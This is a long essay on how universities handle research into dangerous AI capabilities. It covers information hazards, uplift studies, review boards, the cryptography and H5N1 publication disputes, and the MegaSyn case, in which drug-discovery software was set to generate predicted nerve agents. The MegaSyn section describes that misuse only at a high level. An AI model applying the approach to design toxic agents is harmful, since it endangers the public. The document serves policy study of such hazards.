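# Studying Dangerous AI Capabilities in Universities: Openness, Information Hazards and Review

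## What dual-use research is and why AI safety work includes it

Dual-use research produces results that people can use both for good and to cause serious harm. A study of how an infection moves through a city can help a health ministry decide where to vaccinate first, but it can also help someone who wants to spread the infection. In arms control and export control, the term usually means technology with both civilian and military uses. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) traces this sense to American concern about the peaceful technologies that underlie weapons of mass destruction. The wider sense is more useful for research in general, because whether a use is civilian or military does not determine whether it is harmful.

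AI safety is the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, either through misuse or by acting in ways their makers did not intend. Part of the field studies dangerous capabilities, which are abilities of an AI system that could contribute to serious harm, such as attacking computers or helping to make a weapon. A test of what a system can do is called a capability evaluation. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), the International AI Safety Report 2026 concluded that general-purpose AI systems can already supply detailed information relevant to biological and chemical weapons, including laboratory instructions and help with failed experiments. Some of the research into these capabilities takes place in universities, which expect researchers to work freely and publish their results in full.

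Uplift is how much an AI system or a publication adds to what a person could already do, so it depends on the person's skill and the other tools available. Suppose 30 of 100 beginners finish a difficult task with an AI system, and 25 of 100 finish it with only a search engine. The system's uplift is five percentage points for beginners and zero for experts who would all have finished anyway. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities from a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, call such experiments uplift studies and note that AI companies have run them on the planning of biological attacks. The results go out of date quickly. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, cite evaluations from 2023 and 2024 in which language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots,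 added only marginally to the biological risk from ordinary internet search, but the models of 2026 are several generations newer.

### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may do harm or "enable some agent to cause harm". He leaves false information aside because many of the ways it does damage are obvious.

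Bostrom distinguishes several kinds of information hazard, which affect what a paper can safely include. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, because a competent developer may need only to learn that something is possible to work out the rest. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to information that is already public. A person who wants to do harm has countless options, most of them poor, and a well-meant article on society's worst weak points can show them which ones would work. Redaction, or leaving chosen details out of a published paper, helps against data hazards but does little about an idea hazard if the paper's title reveals that the thing works. Bostrom also warns that clumsy suppression can backfire, since an adversary may infer from the secrecy that the idea is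 valuable.

In many of Bostrom's examples, information gives one party an advantage over another. A burglar benefits from knowing when the owners will be home, which Bostrom calls an enemy hazard. The party with the advantage need not intend harm. A job applicant who knows more than the others harms them by getting the job. Information can also do harm without an adversary. People in a society with little corruption may behave honestly because they expect others to, and true news that many officials take bribes can undo that expectation and leave nearly everybody worse off.

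The remedy for an information hazard depends on whether there is an adversary. If there is, it can help to withhold a detail or check who is asking for it. If there isn't, there is nobody to keep the detail from, and Bostrom notes that the danger sometimes comes from partial information, in which case the remedy is to publish more. Research on dangerous capabilities mostly raises the worry that a paper will make an attack easier, but it can also cause harm without helping an adversary. For example, a truthful report that AI systems pass university examinations undetected might discourage honest students.

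Calling a result an information hazard does little to settle how it should be handled. Bostrom catalogued the ways information can harm, but explicitly left aside how common or serious those harms are and how they compare with the benefits. In many cases, he thinks, the best response is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist. The balance of harms and benefits also differs between fields. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites Shevlane and Dafoe's 2020 argument that whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders depends on the structure of the field, so AI researchers should not simply adopt the disclosure habits of software security. A software company can often fix a flaw soon after someone reports it, but a weakness in human biology or in a whole class of AI models may have no such fix.

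### Why safety researchers study the capabilities they fear

One reason AI safety work includes dual-use research is to measure risks. Suppose a museum wants to lend visitors an AI guide, but its staff worry that the guide will help children cheat in the annual treasure hunt. A researcher gives the guide to 20 visitors and only the printed leaflet to 20 others, then counts how many in each group find the prize without solving the clues. Comparing the groups gives the museum an estimate of how much the guide helps people cheat. But if the visitors give up after one lazy question, a guide that would reveal the answer to a more persistent visitor will look safe. The researcher therefore has to coach them to try hard, and other people could use the coaching notes to cheat.

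Researchers may also want to make a threat credible enough for others to act. Suppose a town library's staff read a memo warning that a chatbot could talk them into cancelling overdue fines, but nobody changes anything. A student then builds such a chatbot and, with the director's consent, has it phone the desk about ten invented accounts. It gets eight fines cancelled, and the library tightens its rules within the week. Song and colleagues discuss the general problem, which the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma": early action against an emerging risk may prove unnecessary or ineffective, while waiting for clear evidence may leave society unprepared. A demonstration supplies evidence before the harm occurs, but it also shows everyone else that the harm is possible, which is almost exactly Bostrom's idea hazard. A researcher who needs attention or funding also has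 a motive to choose the most alarming demonstration.

The remaining reason is to build and test a defence. A chess club that wants software to detect players who secretly consult a computer needs examples of games in which someone did. So a researcher writes a discreet cheating program, has volunteers play 200 games with it and 200 without, trains the detector on half of the games and tests it on the rest. The club then has a detector with a known error rate, but it also has a cheating program, which other clubs would need in order to check the detector thoroughly.

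These purposes call for different amounts of disclosure. Researchers can often publish a measurement as a number. A demonstration has to convince sceptics, but these may be a few officials rather than the public. Outsiders need to test a defence by attacking it, which requires attack material or the means to make it. Defensive work can therefore create the strongest pressure to share something harmful, even though it sounds the most innocent of the three.

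Song and colleagues write that to assess certain hazards, researchers must elicit, or deliberately draw out, potentially dangerous capabilities. These range from knowledge useful for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to psychological manipulation, AI research and the ability to act without supervision. They judge that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. In one case, people found only after a system's release that it answered dangerous requests in an unusual format. They therefore want more reliable methods of elicitation, but warn that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities, as opposed to just testing for them, "could be sensitive to share". They also think a company or country should tell others when it discovers that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse. This implies sharing the finding more widely than the technique.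 The museum example shows why the two are hard to separate. Readers have little reason to believe a reassuring result unless they know how hard the testers tried, and explaining that partly reveals the technique.

### What universities expect of research

In 1942, the sociologist Robert K. Merton described a set of norms that he thought governed science. The relevant norm here is the one he called communism, which later writers often call communalism. It holds that findings come from a shared effort and belong to the community, and that a scientist can claim only the credit for a discovery. Secrecy is the opposite of this norm. Merton's other norms were universalism (judging a claim without regard to who makes it), disinterestedness and organised scepticism. Organised scepticism depends heavily on sharing, because scientists cannot test findings that are kept from them.

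The norm of openness matters in practice because it lets other people replicate a study. *Autonomous Research Agents* points out that others cannot reproduce a result when the codebase is withheld. Outside testers who get only brief, limited access to a model likewise cannot reproduce claims about its safety, and they are more likely to miss a danger. Many fields already have a reproducibility crisis, which Tomašev and colleagues attribute to conflicting incentives, since prestige and funding go to new, positive results. When a paper on a dangerous capability omits its methods, readers must take on trust a new, striking and alarming claim, the kind that most needs checking.

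Academic freedom is scholars' freedom to choose their questions, pursue them and publish the answers without interference. It developed largely to protect them from churches, governments and donors. Its defenders can point to the Soviet Union, where the state condemned genetics as "bourgeois pseudoscience" and banned it. A committee that can stop a study because its results might be dangerous will remind some of them of that history, even if the committee means well.

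Careers depend on publication as well. Tomašev and colleagues describe science as an economy in which researchers invest effort in exchange for priority and reputation, while peer review and the tenure system allocate the rewards. A doctoral student who spends two years on a result that must stay secret has little to show a hiring committee. Many universities also require students to deposit the finished thesis in a library or public archive, with at most a temporary embargo. Students share offices, code and servers, and after a few years they leave with what they know. A company can restrict access to a hazardous project and keep paying its staff as before, which would be much harder for a university department.

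Bostrom sketches two ways scholars might respond to information hazards. They could qualify the commitment to truth that is official policy in most universities, ask which areas of knowledge deserve support, and bring in outsiders to help decide, since scholars are likely to favour their own field. Or they could stay loyal to free inquiry and accept the losses, on the grounds that it has brought great benefits and that trying to steer it is dangerous. Bostrom does not choose between them, but he observes that perhaps the strongest reason for refusing every exception itself rests on an information hazard, because convenient exceptions could erode fragile norms of truthful reporting.

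Secrecy can also damage safety directly. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, too much secrecy obstructs international cooperation, preparation for epidemics and independent safety research, among other things. Scientists had the same argument over cryptography in the 1970s and H5N1 influenza in 2011.

### What ordinary university review covers

Research universities already have committees that can stop a study. The best known is the institutional review board (IRB), which protects research participants. In the United States, its duties come from a federal regulation called the Common Rule, whose current version, the Department of Health and Human Services' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2018), took effect in July 2018. Simmons University's *Key Changes in the Revised Common Rule* (2019) defines a human subject as a living person from whom an investigator gets information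 or biological samples through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information or samples the investigator obtains, uses or generates. A study with no human subjects does not need the board's approval.

Even when a study has participants, the board looks mainly at risks to them. SACHRP, an advisory committee to the US health secretary, noted in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) that the approval criteria mention only risks to "subjects". Under the regulation, boards also should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". That clause excludes most information hazards, because someone who misuses a published paper is applying knowledge that the research produced. One argument for the clause is that a board free to weigh effects on public policy, which the clause gives as its example, could block a study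 because its findings might be politically awkward.

SACHRP recommended that review boards also consider risks to outsiders, but only when those risks are more than minimal and follow directly from the research. It found that many boards already do this. For example, if a volunteer in an infection study passes the disease to a relative at home, the board should count the relative's illness, but not a bad reaction to an unusual treatment for it, which is too remote. The recommendation covers only the review of studies that already have human subjects.

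Much computing research has no human subjects. *ESR* (2021), a paper from Stanford University, concluded that most AI research escapes review by IRBs because most current readings of the Common Rule place harm to society outside their remit. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), such boards were historically rare in computer science compared with medicine and the social sciences, but were becoming more common. *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) reports that when security researchers approach a board about a software weakness they have found, it may decline the case because it involves no human subjects, or lack the expertise to judge it. An uplift study is different because it recruits people. A board reviewing the museum experiment would ask whether the 40 visitors had consented and who would see their answers, but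 it would not normally ask whether the coaching notes might help future cheats.

Institutional biosafety committees are meant to consider laboratory staff, public health and the environment, but they review only work with certain materials. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, sets their scope in guidelines that, according to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, apply to work with genetic material that scientists have recombined or synthesised. A draft policy, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), would widen this to all biohazards, including natural pathogens and toxins. Each committee would have at least five members, two of them from outside the institution, and would make its own assessment of how securely the laboratory must contain the material. The draft still covers only biomedical research "in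 laboratory settings", which it defines by the physical containment level of the facility. It mentions organisms that scientists create with the help of AI, but only as materials in a laboratory, and a design that exists only on a computer contains no biohazard as the draft uses the term.

A researcher might build a program that attacks other computers and run it on machines in a university building. The experiment has no human participants for the IRB to protect and no organism for the biosafety committee to contain. If the program escaped, it could damage a stranger's computer as directly as the volunteer's infection harmed the relative. The university may have network security rules, but they do not cover whether the experiment is worth doing. The law does not stop universities from reviewing such work, however. NIH would let an institution give its biosafety committee duties beyond the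 policy's scope, and a few universities, including Zurich and Stanford, have set up committees that consider harm to society.

### Four separate decisions

Work of this kind involves four decisions, and people who don't separate them tend to misunderstand each other's arguments. The first is whether to do the work at all. Bostrom points out that people can respond to hazardous knowledge without censorship, by investing less in discovering it. In practice, the question is often whether researchers could learn the same thing from a harmless substitute. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether AI systems follow long instructions accurately can test them on furniture assembly, though a skeptic may reply that success with a bookcase predicts little about success in a laboratory.

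The work has to be contained even if the researchers never publish it. Tomašev and colleagues recommend that AI agents doing research on AI run in strict isolation, with no web access and no way to obtain more computing power. Containment also has to guard against theft and carelessness, such as a visitor copying a file or a student leaving a password in a shared folder.

Researchers must decide separately whether to publish the finding, the method, the code, the data and the model. A team can report that a capability exists but withhold the means of producing it. Researchers can release more later, but a journal that retracts a paper cannot recall the copies already distributed. However, each detail the team withholds leaves critics with less evidence to check.

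The rest can be shared through tiered access, which gives people different amounts of hazardous material according to who they are and what they need. Tomašev and colleagues describe one version for AI systems that do sensitive research: users from trusted academic or government institutions can reach the system only through a monitored connection, after an identity check, and the operator can audit what they do and cut them off. Developers of open-weight models give up that control, because anyone can download, run and alter the model's parameters. Restricting access also concentrates power in those who grant it, and a capable researcher at an unknown institution may find it hard to qualify. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* cautions that people get around access controls and that human review can become perfunctory, and it recommends combining several safeguards so that the failure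 of one does not expose everything.

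## Two earlier disputes over publication: cryptography and H5N1 influenza

Cryptography is the making and breaking of codes. Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which deciphers foreign governments' messages and protects those of the United States, had a near monopoly on advanced American work in the field. In 1976 Martin Hellman of Stanford University and his student Whitfield Diffie published the principles of public-key cryptography. In older systems, two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange coded messages. In a public-key system, each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and keeps secret a second key, which is the only one that can decrypt it. The NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had not seen secret material. It still regarded their technique as classified, according to an internal history that Corrigan-Gibbs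 (2014) quotes in *Stanford Magazine*.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society that had published Hellman's papers and was planning a symposium at Cornell University that October. Meyer warned that the society and its authors might face prosecution because federal arms export rules covered cryptography. He gave only his home address, but two reporters at *Science* found out that he worked for the NSA. Wallerstein (1982) notes in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that the agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied trying to suppress scholarship and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

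Hellman had earlier asked NSA staff which topics he should avoid, but they would not tell him. He now asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, whether he could go on publishing. Hellman granted that secrecy about codes had helped the Allies in the Second World War, but argued that businesses now needed encryption too, and that weak commercial codes were themselves a threat to national security. Schwartz concluded that publication was legal. The only law the government could plausibly use against Hellman was the Arms Export Control Act, and a prosecution under it might fail on free-speech grounds. Schwartz told Hellman that Stanford would defend him in court, but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him.

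Hellman's students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig had expected to present their own work at Cornell. Schwartz advised against it, because Stanford did not employ them and might struggle to justify paying their legal bills, and because a long court case would be harder on a new PhD than on a tenured professor. After talking to their families, they stood on the stage while Hellman presented for them. The government took no action, but one unofficial letter had kept the most junior researchers from presenting their own results.

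In 1978 the Patent Office issued a legally binding order that George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, keep an encryption device secret from everyone except federal agents or risk two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The order gave no reason, end date or route of appeal, and the office lifted it that June after protests and press coverage. In January 1987, at the US Army's request, the office issued another order, this time on a method that lets people prove their identity without revealing anything an eavesdropper could reuse. The three Israeli inventors had lectured on it the previous summer in Israel, Europe and the United States. Landau recounts in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* that the office told them to warn every American who had heard the details, then withdrew the order within two days of American scientists' calls to the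 NSA.

### What the NSA wanted

The NSA worried mainly that foreign governments might read American papers and then adopt codes the agency could not break, notice weaknesses in their own codes, or learn how to attack American ones. Codes also stay in service for a long time, so a published advance could shorten the life of machines already in use. Wallerstein writes that in 1982 the United States still used some equipment from soon after the Second World War, while the NSA was designing codes to last until 2030. But Wallerstein also thought secrecy could harm security, since companies without good encryption would be vulnerable to foreign agents who wanted to tamper with their data.

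Inman visited Berkeley and Stanford to learn why academics cared about encryption, which, as far as he knew, only governments and drug dealers bought. An NSA panel then gave him three options: do nothing, seek a new law, or rely on voluntary cooperation. He first sought a law like the Atomic Energy Act, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, but neither Congress nor the Carter administration wanted one.

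The NSA could also influence cryptography research through its funding. From 1977 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of American university research, sent the cryptography proposals it received to the NSA for comment. In 1980 the NSA objected to two of them, by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, who had helped invent RSA, the public-key system that later secured most encrypted internet traffic. It judged that the likely results would seriously harm national security if published, and suggested that the two men talk to the NSA about funding instead. The NSF funded both projects, but it required Adleman to report any result that might need classification and to withhold it for up to 60 days while officials decided. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Rivest worked, objected to the wording and negotiated a different version.

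### Voluntary review before publication

In 1980 the American Council on Education formed the Public Cryptography Study Group to find a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they had neither sought nor received security clearances and so could not assess the need for secrecy themselves. They proposed that authors could send a manuscript to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would promptly return it with any changes it requested and, as far as it could, its reasons. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Even after an appeal, neither author nor publisher would have to comply.

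Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He thought it was too hard to separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, and he feared that a voluntary scheme would be a first step towards a compulsory one. He also believed that private companies' vulnerability to electronic spying was a greater danger than anything academics might publish.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers according to Wallerstein, or 35 according to Landau, and both report that it raised concerns about only two. Wallerstein adds that all parties were satisfied with how those two cases were settled. By January 1988 the total had passed 500, and the agency would tell Landau only that it had requested changes in "a small number". At least one researcher had left work unpublished at its request. These counts don't include papers whose authors never sent them to the agency, or projects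 that people dropped because they feared the outcome. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through while the journal and the agency were reviewing it at the same time.

Accounts differ on how the scheme ended. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that researchers used it for about a decade, until it "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography multiplied. But the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes it as still in effect, with few requests for changes and no apparent long-term chilling effect on research. The NSA may have kept the scheme open after most authors stopped using it. The conditions that had made it workable were disappearing. Wallerstein had counted only a few dozen cryptographers, most of whom worked together, and fewer than 100 papers a year, with one expert agency to read them. The growing commercial field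 had far more authors. The NSA also had influence through research grants and the national standards that companies followed when choosing a code.

Inman later concluded that the damage had been smaller than he had feared, because buyers outside government took up strong encryption slowly. Asked what he would do differently, he said he would have wanted to know how quickly good codes could reach companies. Hellman also came to regret that, in the heat of the dispute, he had listened to his ego instead of working out what was right.

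### The Corson report and NSDD-189

The wider dispute in the early 1980s was about the Soviet Union's use of American science. In 1981, the presidents of Stanford, MIT and three other universities wrote to three cabinet secretaries to protest attempts to extend export restrictions to campuses. The National Academies printed their letter as an appendix to *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), a study by a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, sponsored by the Defense Department and the NSF. The panel agreed that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology, but found that very little of it came from universities and open publication.

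Corson's panel wanted to leave most university research unrestricted, and to consider classifying government-funded work that would clearly lead to military products within a short time. It also defined a narrow grey area between the two. Research fell into this area only if the technology was developing quickly and either had direct military uses or was dual-use and involved production techniques. The technology also had to offer the Soviet Union a significant near-term military benefit and be unavailable from any country with weaker controls. The last condition matters for any decision to withhold a result, because withholding it achieves little if people can get the same thing elsewhere.

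For grey-area work, the panel accepted written agreements that excluded nationals of certain countries from a project and gave the funding agency 60 days to ask for changes to a manuscript, though the university would keep the right to publish. The panel doubted that cryptography's voluntary review would suit other fields. It preferred "security by accomplishment" to security by secrecy, since controls can also slow a country's own scientists.

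President Reagan's administration adopted a simpler rule in September 1985, National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). It covers federally funded fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Those results are to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the government must classify the work. Agencies must decide whether to classify research before they award a grant, and review their grants periodically afterwards. They may not restrict the conduct or reporting of unclassified research, except as federal statutes provide.

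The directive left out the panel's grey area, which gave researchers more certainty but left officials with no agreed way to handle results that were too hazardous to publish openly and too useful to classify. Classification also fits badly with university life. Corson's panel noted that most universities refuse classified work and some allow it only off campus. The directive's exception for statutes drew criticism from the start. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article from the period, called it a loophole that still let the administration control unclassified work. In a 2010 memo reported by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a senior Defense Department official wrote that classification was "the only appropriate mechanism" and that the department would impose no other restrictions.

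### Research security in 2025 and 2026

It is unclear whether the current administration still treats NSDD-189 as binding, but Congress has used its exception for statutes. According to the Association of American Universities, the defence act for 2025 bars Defense Department money from universities that do fundamental research with organisations on an official list of foreign entities, and the act for 2026 extends the limits on such collaboration. Policymakers call measures like these research security, and their aim is to protect research from theft and foreign interference. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* explains that they generally apply to federally funded basic and applied research of the kind scientists would normally publish, which is almost exactly the research NSDD-189 covers.

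The executive branch has gone further in 2026. In January the Defense Department, now calling itself the Department of War, announced a Fundamental Research Security Initiative in *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*. In August it ordered 30 universities to investigate their ties with China, Russia and Iran by the end of the month or risk losing federal funding, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP) newsletter *The Week of Aug 24, 2026* (2026). By October, universities were cutting foreign research ties to comply, Peck (2026) reported in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) aims to protect sensitive science "without unduly slowing the pace of innovation" and, according to AIP, tightens limits on passing know-how to China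 in AI and several other fields.

Most of these rules restrict whom researchers work with and leave them free to publish. An American laboratory can still publish a paper that anyone in Beijing can read, but its university may lose money because a colleague in Beijing helped write it. Corson's panel drew a similar distinction because it worried most about the know-how a visitor picks up by working on a project for a long time. The rules do little about information hazards, though, since a team with no foreign partners can publish a dangerous method without breaking any of them.

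A rule has a chilling effect when people give up things it allows because they fear penalties or cannot tell where the limits are. The Times Higher Education's *Tighter research security has 'chilling effect' on collaboration* (2026) describes a University of Manchester report that found research-security measures had this effect on collaboration and recorded academics' criticism of them. Academics' accounts are good evidence that they feel deterred, but weaker evidence of how much work is lost. The universities that cut ties under the Pentagon's order are a different case, because ending some of those ties was presumably intended. Researchers have had some success in pushing back. The NSF dropped several of its most controversial proposals on grants, though McKenzie (2026), in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions*, reports that it still faces calls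 to revise its research-security policies.

Europe is having the same debate. In an October 2026 lecture summarised in the Asser Institute's *Why research security must also protect academic freedom* (2026), the legal scholar Machiko Kanetake argued that governments increasingly use research security to stay economically competitive as well as to keep dangerous technology from spreading. She wants universities to question restrictions, not only carry them out.

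### The H5N1 papers

In biology, the main forum for these questions was the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel that advises the United States government. Soon after it was created in 2005, the board considered a paper in *Science* on reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus and voted unanimously for publication. The journal's editor, Donald Kennedy, said he would have published the paper even if the board had voted against it. Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022), in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*, treat that remark as a warning about leaving such decisions to scientists and publishers.

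In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, submitted papers showing that laboratory-modified H5N1 bird flu could pass through the air between ferrets, a common stand-in for humans in influenza research. Ordinary H5N1 rarely infects people, but 52% of the 854 people with infections recorded by 2016 had died, compared with about 2.5% of those infected in the 1918 pandemic. Evans and colleagues cite an estimate of 20 million to 1.6 billion deaths if a strain as deadly as ordinary H5N1 began to spread between people. It is very uncertain whether that would happen, and they acknowledge that the modified strains were less deadly, at least in ferrets.

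In November 2011 the advisory board recommended that the authors leave out key details of their methods. A World Health Organization panel then supported full publication because of the research's value to public health. In March 2012, after the authors had revised both papers and given further reasons to expect health benefits, the advisory board reversed its advice, and both papers appeared in full. Michael Imperiale, a virologist and founding member of the board, later said that the journals, the authors and NIH had not heeded the original recommendation. His account is in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025).

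### Why redaction failed

The board could only advise, and the authors and editors made the final decision. The government had no power to redact a paper it did not own or control. It could formally classify some research, but that would have kept the details from foreign health ministries as well as from criminals. Officials were also supposed to leave fundamental research open as far as they could under NSDD-189.

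Redaction would have been hard to carry out even with a willing editor. The board had wanted to withhold information about the virus's mutations, but laboratories monitoring wild birds for dangerous changes in the virus would need that information to know what to look for. Someone would have had to decide which laboratories in many countries qualified, check the people who asked, send them the details and stop them from passing the details on. Nobody had built such a system, so redaction would have kept the information from these laboratories too. The board conceded in 2016 that efforts to limit unclassified information to those who needed it had been "to date unsuccessful". Repositories have since tried to limit access to some biological data in this way.

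The timing was also bad, because the groups had already finished the experiments and knew how to repeat them by the time the manuscripts reached the journals. The dispute itself publicized the fact that airborne spread between mammals was possible, an idea hazard that redaction cannot remove.

Redaction worked better in another case that Evans and colleagues describe. Researchers found what seemed to be a new form of botulinum toxin, the deadliest toxin known, and no antitoxin was known to work against it. They agreed to withhold its genetic sequence until somebody had a treatment, and published the sequence in 2015 after tests showed that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin. The researchers themselves supported the delay and knew what would end it. With H5N1, no comparable event would have made the details safe to release.

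### The first policies and the journals' response

In 2012 the United States government issued its first policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC), life-science research that people could directly misapply to cause serious harm. If a funding agency could not reduce a project's risks in other ways, it could classify the work in accordance with NSDD-189 or ask the researchers to redact their papers voluntarily. This raised the same difficulty the board had faced, because the directive protects open university research.

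Attention then moved from the papers to the experiments, and accidents became as much of a concern as misuse. In 2014 the government paused funding for certain gain-of-function studies on influenza and two coronaviruses. Such studies give an organism new or stronger properties. In 2016 the advisory board concluded that scientists should not do some of this research at all, because the risk of a release outweighed the benefits. Policy guidance in 2017 still relied on voluntary redaction, and the government has since rewritten its rules in 2024 and 2026.

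The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) found that agencies and journals had rarely restricted a publication. Journals had no common policy, and their editors had no regular way to ask government experts about a worrying manuscript. The DURC rules did not cover researchers at institutions without federal money. The committee judged that stepping in before or during the research was likely to work better than doing so at publication.

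The American Society for Microbiology, which publishes several journals, set up a Responsible Publications Committee after the H5N1 dispute. The committee flags papers that may contain dual-use research of concern and sends them to a varied group of experts for further review. By 2025 it had asked authors for changes but had not rejected any paper over safety or security. Like the NSA's concern about two papers out of 46, this might mean that serious hazards are rare, or that reviewers at this stage are reluctant to say no. Imperiale, who takes the second possibility seriously, told the 2025 workshop that publication is "way too late in the process" to stop dangerous work, that many reviewers don't know what to look for, and that an author facing a strict journal can try others until one accepts the paper.

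### When censorship might be justified

If voluntary restraint is this weak, governments could be given the power to compel it, and Evans and colleagues argue that in rare cases they should have it. Scientists are poorly placed to judge security risks, which may depend on secret intelligence, and publishing advances their careers. Suppose a laboratory found an easy way to make a pathogen as contagious, deadly and untreatable as smallpox. Anyone who insisted that its members alone may decide whether to publish the method would have to believe that the value of scientific knowledge always outweighs the harm it can do. Evans and colleagues think that position is implausibly extreme, even for someone who values knowledge for its own sake.

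Defenders of openness reply that restrictions slow the research that produces vaccines and treatments. The philosopher David Resnik adds that the threat of censorship can deter researchers even if officials never censor anything. These are strong reasons to keep censorship rare, but it may still be justified in the smallpox case, where a single paper could cause more deaths than openness is likely to prevent.

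The more troubling reply is that repressive governments could use the same argument, since they routinely justify censorship by pointing to the dangers of what they suppress. Evans and colleagues accept this, and add that even honest regulators would be biased towards restriction, because they are blamed if research they allowed leads to a disaster but get little credit if it leads to a cure decades later. Inman's overestimate of the harm from public cryptography fits that pattern, although one case cannot show how common the error is.

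Evans and colleagues therefore propose limits borrowed from free-speech law. The body that decides should be independent of politicians and of the agencies that fund the research. The American advisory board fell short of this because NIH coordinated it while funding research like the ferret studies, and dismissed its founding members in 2014 as concern about such research was growing. The most intrusive restrictions should also serve a compelling interest, such as preventing a pandemic, cover no more than that interest requires, and be the least restrictive means available. Evans and colleagues compare such restrictions to a ban on bomb-making instructions, an example from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon. A state can ban the instructions without becoming entitled to ban revolutionary politics, provided the law is narrow enough that nobody could reasonably object to it.

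A court might still have trouble applying this test to H5N1. Preventing a pandemic is clearly a compelling interest, and withholding a few details is much less restrictive than suppressing two whole papers. But without a way to send those details to public health laboratories, even a short redaction would have kept them from people working to prevent a pandemic.

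## The drug-discovery model that proposed nerve agents (2021–2022)

The H5N1 experiments needed specialised laboratories, live virus and ferrets. A decade later, two employees of Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company in Raleigh, North Carolina, alarmed the White House with an experiment that ran overnight on an office computer. The company looks for treatments for rare and communicable diseases. Its software, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules that might treat a disease and predicts which would be too toxic to use.

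Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, holds a conference every two years on how new science might affect the threat from chemical and biological weapons. In spring 2021, according to Craig's *Widely Available AI Could Have Deadly Consequences*, the laboratory invited the company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, to speak about how people could misuse his technology. Ekins and his colleagues had worked with neurotoxins and Ebola, but they later wrote that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us". To prepare the talk, they tested what MegaSyn would generate if the aim were harm.

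In under six hours, MegaSyn generated about 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic. They included known chemical weapons such as VX, a nerve agent that can kill a person with an amount the size of a few grains of salt. Many of the others were new, and many of these were predicted to be more toxic than VX. Nobody made or tested the new molecules. The known weapons are good evidence that the software could generate dangerous molecules, but they do little to confirm the predicted toxicity of any particular new one.

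### The authors' decisions

Ekins has said he "hadn't given it a lot of thought" before suggesting the experiment, because time was running out before the talk. He and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist at the company, had been brainstorming what a film villain would do with their software. Urbina started the program one evening and opened the results around noon the next day. In their interviews for Radiolab's *40,000 Recipes for Murder* (2022), neither man mentions asking anyone outside the company first.

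They could perhaps have made the point with a harmless substitute. Asking for molecules with an unwanted but safe property, such as a foul taste, would have shown that the software can pursue a bad aim as readily as a good one. An audience of weapons experts might have been unimpressed, but the company would not have had a file of possible nerve agents to keep secure.

Ekins lost sleep over the list, and he and Urbina thought about deleting it. They decided not to narrow it down further by computer or to test any of the substances. In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe said this was right because they had no reason to go further once they could demonstrate the threat. Urbina encrypted the file and kept it on a computer with no internet connection.

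They then had to decide whether to tell anyone. Ekins thought other people could do the same thing, and might already have done so, so those who could prepare for it needed to know. Urbina worried that they might "inspire instead of prevent". They described the problem to the conference without giving specifics, and in March 2022 they published a short peer-reviewed commentary, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They wrote it with Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory.

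That month, staff from the White House science office and the National Security Council held a video call with the company. They asked whether the list was locked away, and then whether they could have it. Ekins refused, as he had refused other scientists who asked. He feared chemists would look for the molecules easiest to make, and he did not want to be responsible for what followed. Urbina kept the file in case someone else repeated the work and began making the substances.

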